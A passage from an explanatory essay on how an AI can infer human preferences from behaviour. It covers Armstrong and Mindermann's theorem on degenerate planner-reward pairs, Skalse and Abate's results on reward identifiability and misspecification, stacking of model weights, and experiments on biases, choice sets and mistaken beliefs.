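Every compatible pair predicts the record perfectly, so all the likelihoods are equal and the observer's conclusion depends entirely on its prior. An obvious choice is a prior that follows Occam's razor and favours simple explanations. The most general mathematical form of Occam's razor uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while a million coin flips usually need a program about as long as the list of results. Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability.

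This doesn't remove the strange pairs, for the following reasons:

1. Take the simplest pair compatible with the policy. Running its planner on its reward function produces π, so a program for π needs only a few more bits than a program for the pair.
2. A few more bits turn the program for π into the indifferent planner, which outputs π whatever the reward function. The reward function that goes with it is zero everywhere.
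3. Alternatively, a few bits turn π into a reward function, R_π, which gives 1 to whatever action the person would take and 0 to every other action. A greedy planner, which picks the highest immediate reward, then reproduces π.
4. Putting a minus sign in front of both the greedy planner and R_π gives another compatible pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. Each takes at most a fixed number of bits more to describe than the simplest compatible pair, however complicated the person is.

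The opposite reward function, −R, is an even closer alternative. If (p, R) is the pair we would consider correct, then −R explains the same behaviour when paired with a planner that flips the sign of its reward function and then acts as p would. Suppose describing the flip takes 4 extra bits. The observer would favour R over −R by 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94, and no further observation of the person could raise it. An AI that acted on this conclusion would have a 6% chance of pursuing the opposite of what the person wants.

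### What does the theorem leave open?

The proof shows that degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity, but not that they are simpler than the intended pair. If the intended pair were the simplest, and the degenerate pairs were 20 bits more complex, a simplicity prior would favour the intended pair by about a million to one. To conclude that the prior favours a degenerate pair, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the intended pair's complexity to be well above the minimum. They argue for this but label it a conjecture.

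One of their arguments is that the intended pair must contain more detail than the policy. In experiments on anchoring, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes how much that person will pay for things. The intended pair determines these prices, as the policy does, but it also determines how much of each price is a mistake and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures, and a person can change their judgement after hearing an argument. People have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule that separates wants from errors.

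These are good reasons to think that the intended pair is complicated, but they don't show that it is more complicated than the shortest program for the person's behaviour, which is complicated too. If a brain combines wants with a flawed planner, the shortest program for its behaviour might contain both. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the intended pair, because they would have to include it to produce the behaviour.

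The same argument would also seem to rule out using simplicity to choose between theories in physics, yet physicists do use it. Someone could replace the laws of nature with an empty starting state and a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens, and this description would be only slightly longer than the shortest one. But physicists mainly need correct predictions, and all the compatible pairs already agree on those. An AI meant to correct people's mistakes needs the right division between wants and errors, and the brain may not contain such a division. The conjecture is therefore plausible, but much less secure than the theorem.

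The size of the constant also matters. A reviewer of an earlier version of the paper pointed out that it could be large and asked for an upper bound (NeurIPS, 2018). The constant also depends on the programming language. A language that abbreviated the intended pair to a single symbol would make that pair the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann consider only "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions above are short. Designing a language around the intended pair would require already knowing the pair.

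The difficulty arises when the observer tries to learn the planner and the reward function together, guided only by simplicity. It does not make value learning impossible. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) rejects both the view that the result is irrelevant and the view that it supports general scepticism about knowledge.

### Why does varying structure make this harder?

The inverse planning systems described earlier mostly avoid the problem by considering only a few planners. A human model that contains only Boltzmann-rational planners with positive β, for example, excludes the anti-rational smoker. Allowing negative β would bring back the opposite reward function as a hypothesis. For a single choice, someone with β = −1 and reward −R behaves exactly like someone with β = 1 and reward R, because the minus signs cancel in the exponent.

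New branches for human error can have a similar effect. In the earlier smoking example, a contented smoker valued smoking 2 units more than abstaining. A new branch could describe people who want to quit and value smoking 2 units less than abstaining, but whose craving adds s units to smoking at the moment of choice. If s is 4, smoking also comes out 2 units ahead for them, so they smoke exactly as often as the contented smoker. Observing more of these choices never changes the odds between the two explanations.

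If the program draws s at random, the answer depends on the range of s, as it did on the range of k in the walker program. Suppose the observer starts with even odds that the person wants to quit, then sees ten cigarettes. If s is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 4, the probability that the person wants to quit is 0.22. If the range goes up to 10, the probability is 0.67.

Letting the program's structure vary can therefore add wrong explanations of the smoker's behaviour that fit as well as the right one. A language that can express any computable planner can express all of Armstrong and Mindermann's planner-reward pairs, and only the prior can distinguish between them.

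Restricting the form of the reward function can make errors detectable. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* describes a driving scenario in which the researchers couldn't reproduce a simulated driver's behaviour by modelling its limited attention as an extra reward, even after adjusting the noise and discount rate. This result depended on limiting the form of the extra reward. Skalse and Abate observe that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward function. If the reward function can assign any number to any action in any state, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can therefore explain all such behaviour without detecting a bias.

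### What stays ambiguous when the planner is known?

An observer who knows exactly how a person plans can rule out the anti-rational explanation, but usually still can't identify a unique reward function. Skalse and Abate call a reward function partially identifiable when even unlimited data only narrows it down to a set. They prove that two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy if and only if they differ by a combination of two kinds of change.

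One change, potential shaping, moves reward from one time to another. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), and replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 100 at one street corner and 0 everywhere else. A walker gains 90 on reaching the corner and loses 100 on leaving it a step later. Discounted by one step, the loss is also worth 90, so the corner is no more attractive than before.

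The other change, S′-redistribution, alters the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same. Suppose a bus is equally likely to take its passengers to the café or the library. One person values a ride to the café at 10 and a ride to the library at 0, and another has the opposite tastes. The bus is worth an average of 5 to each of them, so if they both value staying at home at 3, they will take the bus equally often.

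This ambiguity is harmless if the environment and discount factor stay the same, because the remaining reward functions all rank every policy in the same order. An AI can therefore plan with any of them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) derives the same ambiguity about shaping for a closely related planner and notes that richer data does not remove it.

Observers learn less from people who never make mistakes. If someone always chooses the café over the doughnut shop and the library, the observer doesn't know which place is second best, and so can't predict where the person will go when the café is closed. A Boltzmann-rational person sometimes makes mistakes, but reveals the ranking by choosing the second-best place more often than the worst. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person would move away from a dangerous hole whichever of two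 rewards was larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, which shows the observer what the optimist wants. This only works if the observer knows that the person is an optimist.

This ambiguity matters when the environment changes, because reward functions that fit the same behaviour can then favour different policies. If the bus starts going only to the café, the person who values the café at 10 should take it, while the person with the opposite tastes should stay at home. An observer who had only seen them take the old bus couldn't tell them apart. Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. If γ falls to 0.8 and the AI keeps the shaped reward function, the gain at the street corner is still 90, but the later loss is discounted to 80. Each visit to the corner then adds a net reward of 10, so the AI might recommend a pointless detour.

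Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny change in how actions affect the world removes any guarantee, as does a tiny change in the discount factor in all but trivial environments. Suppose the café is worth 10,005 to the passenger and the library −9,995, which again average 5. If the chance of reaching the café rises from 50% to 50.1%, the average rises to 25. With the two values swapped, it falls to −15, and the passenger should stay at home. This is a worst case, though. Few people have preferences this extreme, and an observer whose prior favours modest rewards would give these possibilities little weight.

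Watching someone in several environments can also help. If the observer knows that the first bus is worth 5 on average, and that a second bus with an 80% chance of reaching the café is worth 8, then the café must be worth 10 and the library 0. Rawat and Rust report a general proof that sufficiently different environments let an AI transfer what it has learned to a new one, even if it has not fully identified the reward function.

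But however many buses we observed, we could not rule out an anti-rational passenger with the opposite reward function, who would make the same choices on all of them. Behaviour can also leave a person's beliefs uncertain. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies what an observer can conclude about an agent's future actions when it is unsure how the agent thinks the world works.

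### Which extra assumptions could help?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that it can't deduce from observations. One such assumption is that anchoring is a bias, not a preference for paying prices close to a number the person has just seen.

Assuming that people are good at getting what they want rules out the anti-rational planner. Taken too far, however, this assumption favours R_π, under which nobody ever makes a mistake and the smoker wants every cigarette. Preferring simple reward functions excludes R_π but favours the indifferent planner, whose reward function is as simple as possible. Combining the two preferences is more promising, but somebody has to decide how to weigh competence against simplicity. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex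 wouldn't be enough either, because a person who followed the indifferent planner in half of all situations and maximised R_π in the other half could still meet that requirement.

The indifferent planner needs no more computation than the policy itself, so favouring planners that need little computation would not penalise it, though that criterion seems more realistic because human brains are finite. The greedy planner seems slower, because R_π has to run the policy once for every action it evaluates. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a planner that can read its reward function's code could avoid these repeated runs by finding the policy in that code and running it once.

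Listening to what people say does not by itself solve the problem, because speech is also behaviour. Many smokers say they want to quit, and it seems perverse to ignore them. But a rational person might enjoy both smoking and sounding as if they regret it, and the indifferent planner can produce statements of regret as easily as it produces smoking. Armstrong compares this with a dishonest politician's speech, which nobody should take literally.

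To learn from regret, the observer has to assume that it is usually sincere. Suppose a smoker who wants to quit expresses regret with probability 0.9, and a contented smoker does so with probability 0.1. One expression of regret then raises the probability that the person wants to quit from 0.22 in the earlier example to 0.72. But it is hard to know when the assumption holds. People say they love presents that they will never use, for example, so a system would need to understand politeness and social pressure before it could rely on what people tell it.

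An observer might also look at how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet with a strong hand. She may want to win money and judge her chances from the cards, or she may want Bob to win so that she can flatter him, and judge from his confident manner that he has an even stronger hand. Her reward functions in the two cases are exact opposites, but her action is the same. If her decisions came from a program, the observer could check whether it used the cards or Bob's manner. If they came from a brain, the observer would first have to work out which activity represents the cards and which represents a wish to win, so this approach also needs assumptions about what the activity means.

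People routinely judge what others want and often agree, which is good evidence that workable assumptions exist. Since the theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. A model that agrees with onlookers, as in the maze and doughnut-shop experiments, may have captured these assumptions, but the assumptions could still be wrong.

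Nobody knows how many assumptions a machine would need to separate preferences from biases. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of each are enough for an algorithm to correctly interpret the rest of what people have written about them. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases share so much machinery in the brain that the algorithm goes wrong whenever it moves beyond its examples. Greater intelligence wouldn't solve this if the categories themselves were unclear.

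### Can a system learn people's biases from data?

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two sets of assumptions. Both sets include the assumption that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. One set adds that the system knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. The system trains a neural network to imitate how the person plans in those tasks, then adjusts the reward functions for the remaining tasks until the network's output matches the person's behaviour.

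The other method works without known rewards and instead assumes that people are close to optimal. It first trains the network on simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the planner and the reward functions together to fit the person's behaviour.

The researchers tested both methods on random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. The 12 simulated demonstrators were six agents and a noisy version of each. The six were an optimal agent, a Naive and a Sophisticated discounter like those of Evans and colleagues, a short-sighted planner, and two agents that were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. The system had 8,000 demonstrations from each type of agent.

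The reward columns in the table show the percentage of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner could obtain using the inferred reward function. The last column shows the percentage of the optimal demonstrator's actions that the system predicted after the walls had moved. These prediction figures are low partly because several actions were often equally good.

| Method | Reward, average of 12 demonstrators | Reward, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
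|---|---|---|---|
| Network assumes an optimal planner | 67.0 | 87.3 | 61.3 |
| Network assumes a Boltzmann-rational planner | 79.7 | 73.9 | 59.8 |
| Network learns the planner from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 62.0 |
| Network learns both, starting near optimal | 86.4 | 88.5 | 63.6 |
| Network learns both, without that start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 72.4 |
| Exact planner instead of a network | 71.9 | 98.1 | 25.7 |

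The system that learned both the planner and the reward, without starting from a near-optimal planner, predicted actions best, but its reward functions were almost worthless. It had found combinations of planner and reward that explained the behaviour without capturing what the demonstrator wanted, the failure Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The exact planner predicted actions poorly but recovered nearly all the reward, so a developer who checked only the predictions would have chosen the wrong system.

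Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming a fixed one. But replacing an exact planner with a neural network reduced the reward recovered from the optimal demonstrator by about 11 percentage points, and Shah and colleagues conclude that such losses outweigh the benefit of learning biases. Whether they do depends on the demonstrator. The exact planner also recovered more reward than the learned ones from the biased agents without noise, but it recovered less than 10% from two of the noisy agents, which pulled its average below theirs. The researchers recommend a middle ground between learning everything from data and building in known biases.

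*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also uses tasks with known rewards, but proposes learning to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without first fitting a model of the planner. This still requires correct labels for what people wanted in the training tasks. Experimenters can supply these by assigning goals, as they did in the gem puzzles, but a person's errors in a puzzle may be unlike their errors elsewhere. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. A model of how someone plans a route through a maze would be little help in predicting how the same person deals with a craving. Training a system on examples of smoking instead would require someone to label which smokers want to quit.

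## What happens when every available model of the person is wrong?

Different combinations of wants and errors can explain the same behaviour even when one of the observer's hypotheses is exactly right, and usually none is. The walker program, for example, allows for noisy and short-sighted walkers, but not for someone who goes to the doughnut shop only when tired, or to avoid a colleague who sits in the café. A human model is misspecified when no hypothesis in it matches the process that produced the behaviour. Skalse and Abate expect every human model to be misspecified, except perhaps in very narrow domains, because a complete account of how preferences lead to actions would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science.

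Bayes' rule doesn't reveal when every available model of the person is wrong. It still divides all the probability among those models, and as data accumulate, nearly all of it goes to the ones that predict the data best.

### The best predictor can have the wrong goal

Suppose a walker prefers the café but goes to the doughnut shop when tired, which happens on 70% of trips. The observer's program has two paths with fixed settings. On the noisy path, the walker prefers doughnuts and goes to the doughnut shop on 60% of trips. On the temptation path, the walker prefers the café but gives in to doughnuts on 85% of trips. Both paths get the frequency wrong, but the temptation path has the right preference.

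The noisy path predicts slightly better. Its average advantage in log-likelihood per trip is

0.7 × ln(0.60/0.85) + 0.3 × ln(0.40/0.15) ≈ 0.05

This is measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, and means that the noisy path gives a typical trip about 5% more probability. Over 200 independent trips, the advantage adds up to about 10 nats, which makes the odds in favour of the noisy path about e¹⁰, or 22,000 to 1. The observer is then almost certain that the walker prefers doughnuts. Even if the observer had started with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of temptation, the noisy path would still be ahead by 220 to 1.

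### Why do path weights collapse?

Reichelt and colleagues trace this overconfidence to Bayesian model averaging's assumption that exactly one of the paths produced the data. The weights therefore tend to concentrate on a single path, even if several predict about equally well, and which path that is can depend on chance.

For example, suppose a walker visits the café on exactly half of all trips in the long run. One path predicts 60% and the other 40%, so they are equally wrong. In a record of 200 trips with 104 café visits, the first path gets a weight of 0.96. If the next 200 trips include 96 visits and the observer analyses them separately, the first path gets a weight of 0.04. In about 62% of such records, one path or the other gets more than 95% of the weight. With 2,000 trips, this happens in about 88% of records, so more data makes the problem worse.

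Stacking is an alternative that chooses the weights by how well the paths predict together. Write ρ_k(y) for the probability that path k gives to a new observation y, after learning from the earlier data. Stacking picks the weights w_k, which must add up to 1, that maximise the average of

log Σ_k w_k ρ_k(y)

over observations that the paths haven't seen. In the example, 104 café visits out of 200 lead to a weight of 0.6 for the first path, and 96 visits lead to 0.4. The two paths combined then predict 52% or 48%, both close to the truth.

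The observer may not have to set data aside for this. Reichelt and colleagues use an approximation to leave-one-out testing, which estimates how well each path would have predicted each observation from all the others. The approximation assumes that the observations are independent once the path's variables are known, which is reasonable for separate trips but less so for steps that all follow from one plan. Computing the weights adds little time. In their largest model, inference took 700 seconds and stacking took 0.2 seconds.

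The researchers compared stacking against ordinary Bayesian weights, reversible jump MCMC and equal weights for every path. The table shows, in nats per observation, how much worse each alternative predicted new data than stacking did.

| Problem | Bayesian weights | Reversible jump | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 causes, each path sees only one | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.02 |
| Formulas, true one not expressible | −0.001 | −0.08 | −0.31 |
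| Formulas, true one expressible | −0.38 | −2.44 | −2.31 |
| California data | −0.021 | −0.28 | −0.20 |
| Diabetes data | −0.010 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Stroke data | −0.006 | −0.23 | −0.13 |
| Radon in houses | −0.008 | −0.06 | −0.02 |

The 15-cause problem shows the collapse most clearly. Every path is wrong in the same way, because each leaves out 14 relevant variables. The Bayesian weights often concentrated on a single path, which varied between datasets, so they predicted worse than equal weights. On the real data, stacking's lead over Bayesian weights was small, and for diabetes and radon it was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Stacking gained much more when the program could express the true formula, because the inference algorithms struggled with that problem and stacking partly made up for their errors.

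Stacking could in principle overfit the data used to choose the weights. A version based on PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error on new data of a model fitted to limited data, penalizes weights the further they are from equal. In these experiments, no penalty strength improved on plain stacking, and a strong penalty usually made predictions worse.

None of this ensures that the observer infers the right reward function. For the walker who is often tired, stacking would give the noisy path a weight of 0.6 and the temptation path 0.4. Together they predict doughnuts on exactly 70% of trips, but the noisy path, which has the wrong preference, still has more weight. As Reichelt and colleagues explain, a stacking weight estimates how likely a new data point is to come from a given path, so the 0.6 is not the probability that the walker prefers doughnuts. Shah and colleagues' experiment is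 a more extreme case of the same problem, because the system that predicted actions best had learned almost worthless reward functions.

### When does a wrong model still give an acceptable reward?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out exactly which errors in the human model are harmless. Let f be the behavioural model the observer assumes, and g the one that produces the person's behaviour. Each turns a reward function into a policy. If the person's true reward function is R, the observer sees the policy g(R) and, given unlimited data, settles on a reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The assumed model is robust to the error if R′ is always close enough to R.

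They consider two standards for "close enough". The weaker requires R and R′ to have the same optimal policies, so an AI planning with R′ does what is best according to R. The stronger requires R and R′ to rank all policies in the same order. Under either standard, an error is harmless only if the person behaves exactly as f predicts for some reward function equivalent to the true one.

The Boltzmann-rational model meets the weaker standard for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action most often in every state. Their mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. Suppose someone likes the café best, then the library, then the doughnut shop, but goes to the café half the time, the doughnut shop 40% of the time and the library 10%. The observer correctly infers that the café is best but wrongly ranks the doughnut shop above the library, which would matter if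 the café closed.

Under the stronger standard, the only harmless error is a wrong value for β, the person's reliability. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why for a closely related planner. If a person is twice as reliable as the observer assumes, they behave exactly like someone with the assumed reliability and doubled rewards, and doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies.

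These results explain why modelling random noise wrongly is fairly safe but modelling temptation wrongly isn't. If someone who wants to quit smoking still smokes on most occasions, the worse action is the most common one, so the Boltzmann-rational model gives the wrong answer however much data it has. A model that assumes perfect behaviour is worse still. Skalse and Abate prove that it isn't robust to any error.

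### Can a small error in the model cause a large one in the reward?

The 2023 analysis treats two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so it can't distinguish a slight mistake from a disastrous one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between them. It is 0 if the two functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are mostly unrelated. A small distance also limits how much reward an AI can lose by optimising the wrong function.

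They show that the Boltzmann-rational model keeps the error below a chosen distance only if the person always acts as the model predicts for some reward function within that distance of the true one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar assumption about a person who is slightly mistaken about the task. It finds that the learned reward then works about as well in new environments as the person would.

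A tiny error in the predicted behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 chooses the café over the doughnut shop 50.25% of the time if the café is worth 0.01 more to them, and 49.75% of the time if it is worth 0.01 less. Mistaking one case for the other does little harm, since the person barely cares which they get. But Skalse and Abate prove that fixing the overall size of the reward function doesn't remove the problem. Large rewards can cancel each other out, as they did at the street corner in the earlier example of potential shaping, and leave only a slight preference to influence behaviour.

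The results for a wrong discount rate or a wrong model of the world are more troubling. In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that neither error is harmless under either standard. They expected a nearly correct value to lead to a similar ranking of policies, but their 2024 paper shows that this is not guaranteed. However small the error, a true and an inferred reward function can fit the same behaviour and still be at least 0.5 apart. This holds for almost any sensible model with exponential discounting, in any environment where actions make a difference. Estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary considerably, so an observer is unlikely to have the exact rate.

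One of their examples, a slippery grid, shows how a wrong world model can reverse a preference. Suppose a walker believes that a square is icy, and that a step in any direction is equally likely to go straight or to slide diagonally to either side. Someone has in fact gritted the square, so every step goes straight. The observer knows about the grit and assumes that the walker does too. With some invented numbers, the walker's rewards are:

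| Movement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Straight to the right | −1 |
| Diagonally to the right | 2 |
| Straight to the left | 1 |
| Diagonally to the left | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 |

The walker expects a step to the right to be worth (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, a step to the left −1, and a step up or down 0, so the walker steps right. The observer thinks the walker expects to go straight, and therefore infers that the walker likes going straight to the right. An assistant that acted on this inference would help the walker go right, but on gritted ground the walker would be better off going left.

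These preferences are strange, and they have to be stranger still when the mistaken belief is milder. If the walker thought the chance of sliding was only 1%, each diagonal step to the right would have to be worth 199 to produce the same behaviour. As with the bus, this is a worst case.

### How do inferences fare under more natural errors?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion, though they too start with a worst case. For any set of recorded actions in a task with continuous actions, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes but whose reward function is far from the inferred one. The construction makes only the recorded actions more likely, and only under certain reward functions. Real people have no reason to favour the actions an observer happens to record,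 so Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely.

They then prove a more useful result for people who behave more smoothly:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

The error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood lost, in nats, by using the assumed model instead of the real one. The constant c measures how sharply the likelihood peaks around a single best reward function. If the bound holds, halving the error in the human model halves the limit on the error in the reward.

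The bound requires the likelihood to have only one peak. Roughly, this means that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding can't make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, and Skalse and Abate object that nobody has shown it to hold in typical cases. They also object to measuring the distance between the numbers that define two reward functions, since two functions can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders, like the two slight preferences about the café.

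The guarantee can also be very loose. When the model assumes the wrong discount rate, Hong and colleagues bound its error using the number of actions, the largest reward, and the true and assumed discount rates. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount rates of 0.99 and 0.98, the bound is 400 nats per action. A predictor that gives all four actions equal probability has an expected loss of only 1.4 nats per action, so a bound of 400 is almost uninformative.

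Their experiments are better grounds for optimism. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person chose between a modest reward nearby and a larger one past some lava, and the observer had to infer how much the larger reward was worth. The person either underestimated the risk of slipping or discounted the future too steeply. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing video game, the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad from a pilot who misjudged the engine's power or was still learning to fly. In every case, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

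The researchers also collected flights from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. They trained a model to imitate these flights, then gave the observer several models of a person that mixed this imitation with a near-perfect pilot. The closer the model was to the imitation, the smaller the observer's error about the landing pad.

This is encouraging, but the observer inferred only one number in each experiment, so large rewards that cancel out, as in Skalse and Abate's examples, were unlikely to arise. The human models also improved by moving steadily towards the right answer. A researcher who adds one bias at a time to a model of real people has no such target, and might improve the model's predictions while misinterpreting what people want.

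The theorems rule out a general guarantee, while the experiments suggest that ordinary errors are often tolerable. The SIPS mismatch tests suggest that the kind of error matters, since a wrong search budget did much less harm than a wrong heuristic. Skalse and Abate describe how a guarantee might still be possible if the true reward function probably belongs to a restricted set, such as simple functions, and the observer considers only that set. If any two functions in the set that fit the same behaviour are close together, the inferred reward will probably be close to the true one. This requires knowing that people's real preferences belong to the set, and Skalse and Abate don't identify a set for which this is known.

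### Options the person never considered

An observer can also be wrong about which options a person was considering. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger one beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

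The mistake comes from the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which sums over all the available options. If the shopper saw only the flashy packet, they would have bought it whatever they wanted, so the purchase is no evidence of their preferences. But suppose a robot with β = 1 thinks they rejected a second packet, and compares the hypothesis that they prefer the flashy packet by 2 units with the hypothesis that they prefer the other by 2 units. Each shopping trip then multiplies the robot's odds that they prefer the flashy packet by 7.4.

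Freedman and colleagues tested this in four 20-by-20 grid worlds with lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route they had considered, and a robot inferred from it how much the person disliked lava and delay. Regret is how much more reward the robot would have earned if it had known the person's real options. There were 24 cases of each type.

| Had the person considered the best route? | Options the robot assumed | Average regret |
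|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some real options missing | 0.04 |
| Yes | All the real options, plus extra ones | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing and some extra | −0.001 |
| No | All the real options, plus extra ones | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing and some extra | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every type of error, so most of these errors didn't change what the robot did. Some helped by chance, which is why regret can be negative. But when the person hadn't considered the best route and the robot didn't know about some of the routes they had considered, the robot could conclude the opposite of the truth. In one example, the person had considered only two routes, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. Of the routes on the robot's list, this was the longest and had the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked long routes and lava. The largest regret from this type of error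 was 24.7.

The researchers picked most of the options at random, so the averages don't show how often such errors would happen with real people. They also tested a more natural bias, in which the person considered only routes that ended at a square labelled "goal", even though a route that avoided the lava altogether was better. The robot inferred that the person had rejected that better route, and its regret was 0.67.

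Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err on the side of assuming too many options, because the worst type of error happens only when the robot's list leaves out some of the person's real options. A longer list would also tend to make the robot less confident, at least when the person had considered the best option. But it wouldn't help in the peanuts example, where the robot's mistake was to include a packet the shopper hadn't seen.

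### Can mistakes tell the observer more?

The optimist near the dangerous hole revealed more than a rational person would have. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan found that the same can be true of many other biases. They simulated eight departures from rationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. The observer knew exactly which one the person had and had to infer the person's reward function from 64 possibilities. After 30 steps, seven of the eight could be more informative than perfect rationality if present to the right degree. The exception was a bias in how people weigh gains and losses.

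In one example, a driver may or may not care a lot about speed. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges between two other cars in either case, so an observer learns nothing from the manoeuvre about how much the driver cares. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed starts to overtake by going off the road. With four possible reward functions, the observer gained on average only 0.004 nats of information from watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead, but 0.70 nats from one who planned three steps ahead, about half of the 1.39 needed to identify the reward function.

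When Chan and colleagues instead made the observer treat biased people as Boltzmann-rational, the observer often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further away. An observer who assumes they saw both infers that the larger one isn't worth much more to them.

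However, in many cases an observer who knew the kind of bias but was wrong about its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a steep discount rate and a fixed planning horizon, also did less harm than leaving short-sightedness out. These results support adding a branch for temptation to a human model even if nobody knows exactly how strong temptation is. But all the people were simulated, and each had a single bias. Real people have several at once, and researchers don't have a complete list of them.

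People's habits can also change while they are being observed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling uncertain or biased people assumed they follow a fixed policy, and studies how to infer preferences from someone who is still learning.

### Inferring mistaken beliefs about the world

The walker on the gritted square acted sensibly given a false belief about ice. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, likewise assume that an action that looks like a mistake may be close to optimal under the person's own understanding of how actions affect the world. Their method estimates that understanding from behaviour and uses it to infer what the person intended.

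In Lunar Lander, for instance, a pilot who underestimates gravity will come down short of the pad. An observer who assumes the pilot understands the physics would conclude that they were aiming for the spot where they crashed. If the observer instead infers that the pilot misjudges gravity, it can work out where the flight would have ended under the physics the pilot had in mind. Reddy and colleagues found in simulations and in a study with 12 people that their approach inferred intentions more accurately. They also used it to help people control a system they misunderstood.

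xuan, one of the developers of SIPS, recommends the method in an online comment as a very small step towards detecting when a person's model of the world differs from a robot's. The robot could then use that difference to explain behaviour that seems strange or self-defeating.

Estimating beliefs as well as rewards gives the observer more ways to explain the same behaviour. The walker who stepped right might expect ice and like sliding diagonally, or might know about the grit and like going straight. Watching the person in tasks with known goals could help separate their beliefs from their preferences, as long as those beliefs stay the same in other tasks.

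### What can an observer do about it?

Developers can make the human model richer, test whether it fits, and have the AI act cautiously on its conclusions. Chan and colleagues' results are good evidence that richer models help when they include the right kind of bias. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that if a model allows every kind of planner, simplicity alone can't separate what a person wants from the mistakes they make, so each addition to the model needs some independent support.

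A test of fit could have caught the mistake about the tired walker. Two hundred trips would include about 140 visits to the doughnut shop, while the noisy path predicts 120. If the noisy path were correct, 140 or more visits would occur less than 0.3% of the time. The observer could find that its favourite hypothesis fits badly, even though the odds against the only alternative are 22,000 to 1. Freedman and colleagues suggest a simpler check for robots, in which the robot switches to a safe default whenever a person does something its model treats as impossible.

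These tests work only if the model is restricted enough to fail them. The stacked combination of the two paths predicts 70% and passes, even though it favours the wrong preference. The Boltzmann-rational model with an unrestricted reward function can fit almost any policy, so a good fit is no evidence that the inferred reward is right.

Acting cautiously is harder when the observer is confidently wrong. Suppose an assistant could cancel the walker's café membership, and that cancelling would gain 1 unit if the walker prefers doughnuts and lose 100 if not. At odds of 22,000 to 1 in favour of doughnuts, the expected loss from being wrong is less than 0.005 units, so the assistant would cancel. If it instead reserved a 5% probability that all its models are wrong and the walker prefers the café, cancelling would have an expected value of 0.95 − 5 = −4.05, so it would keep the membership. The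 reserve has to stay at 5% however well one path does against the other, because data that only compare wrong models shouldn't reduce it. Somebody also has to choose the size of the reserve, and an assistant with too large a reserve would rarely do anything useful.

Skalse and Abate recommend examining inferred reward functions carefully before relying on them, combining behaviour with other evidence, and using planning methods that allow for the reward function being wrong. Some of these methods penalise side effects, meaning large changes to the AI's surroundings that its task doesn't require. Such a penalty would discourage the assistant from cancelling the membership even if it were certain that the walker preferred doughnuts.

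## Can neural networks that learn values use this kind of inference?

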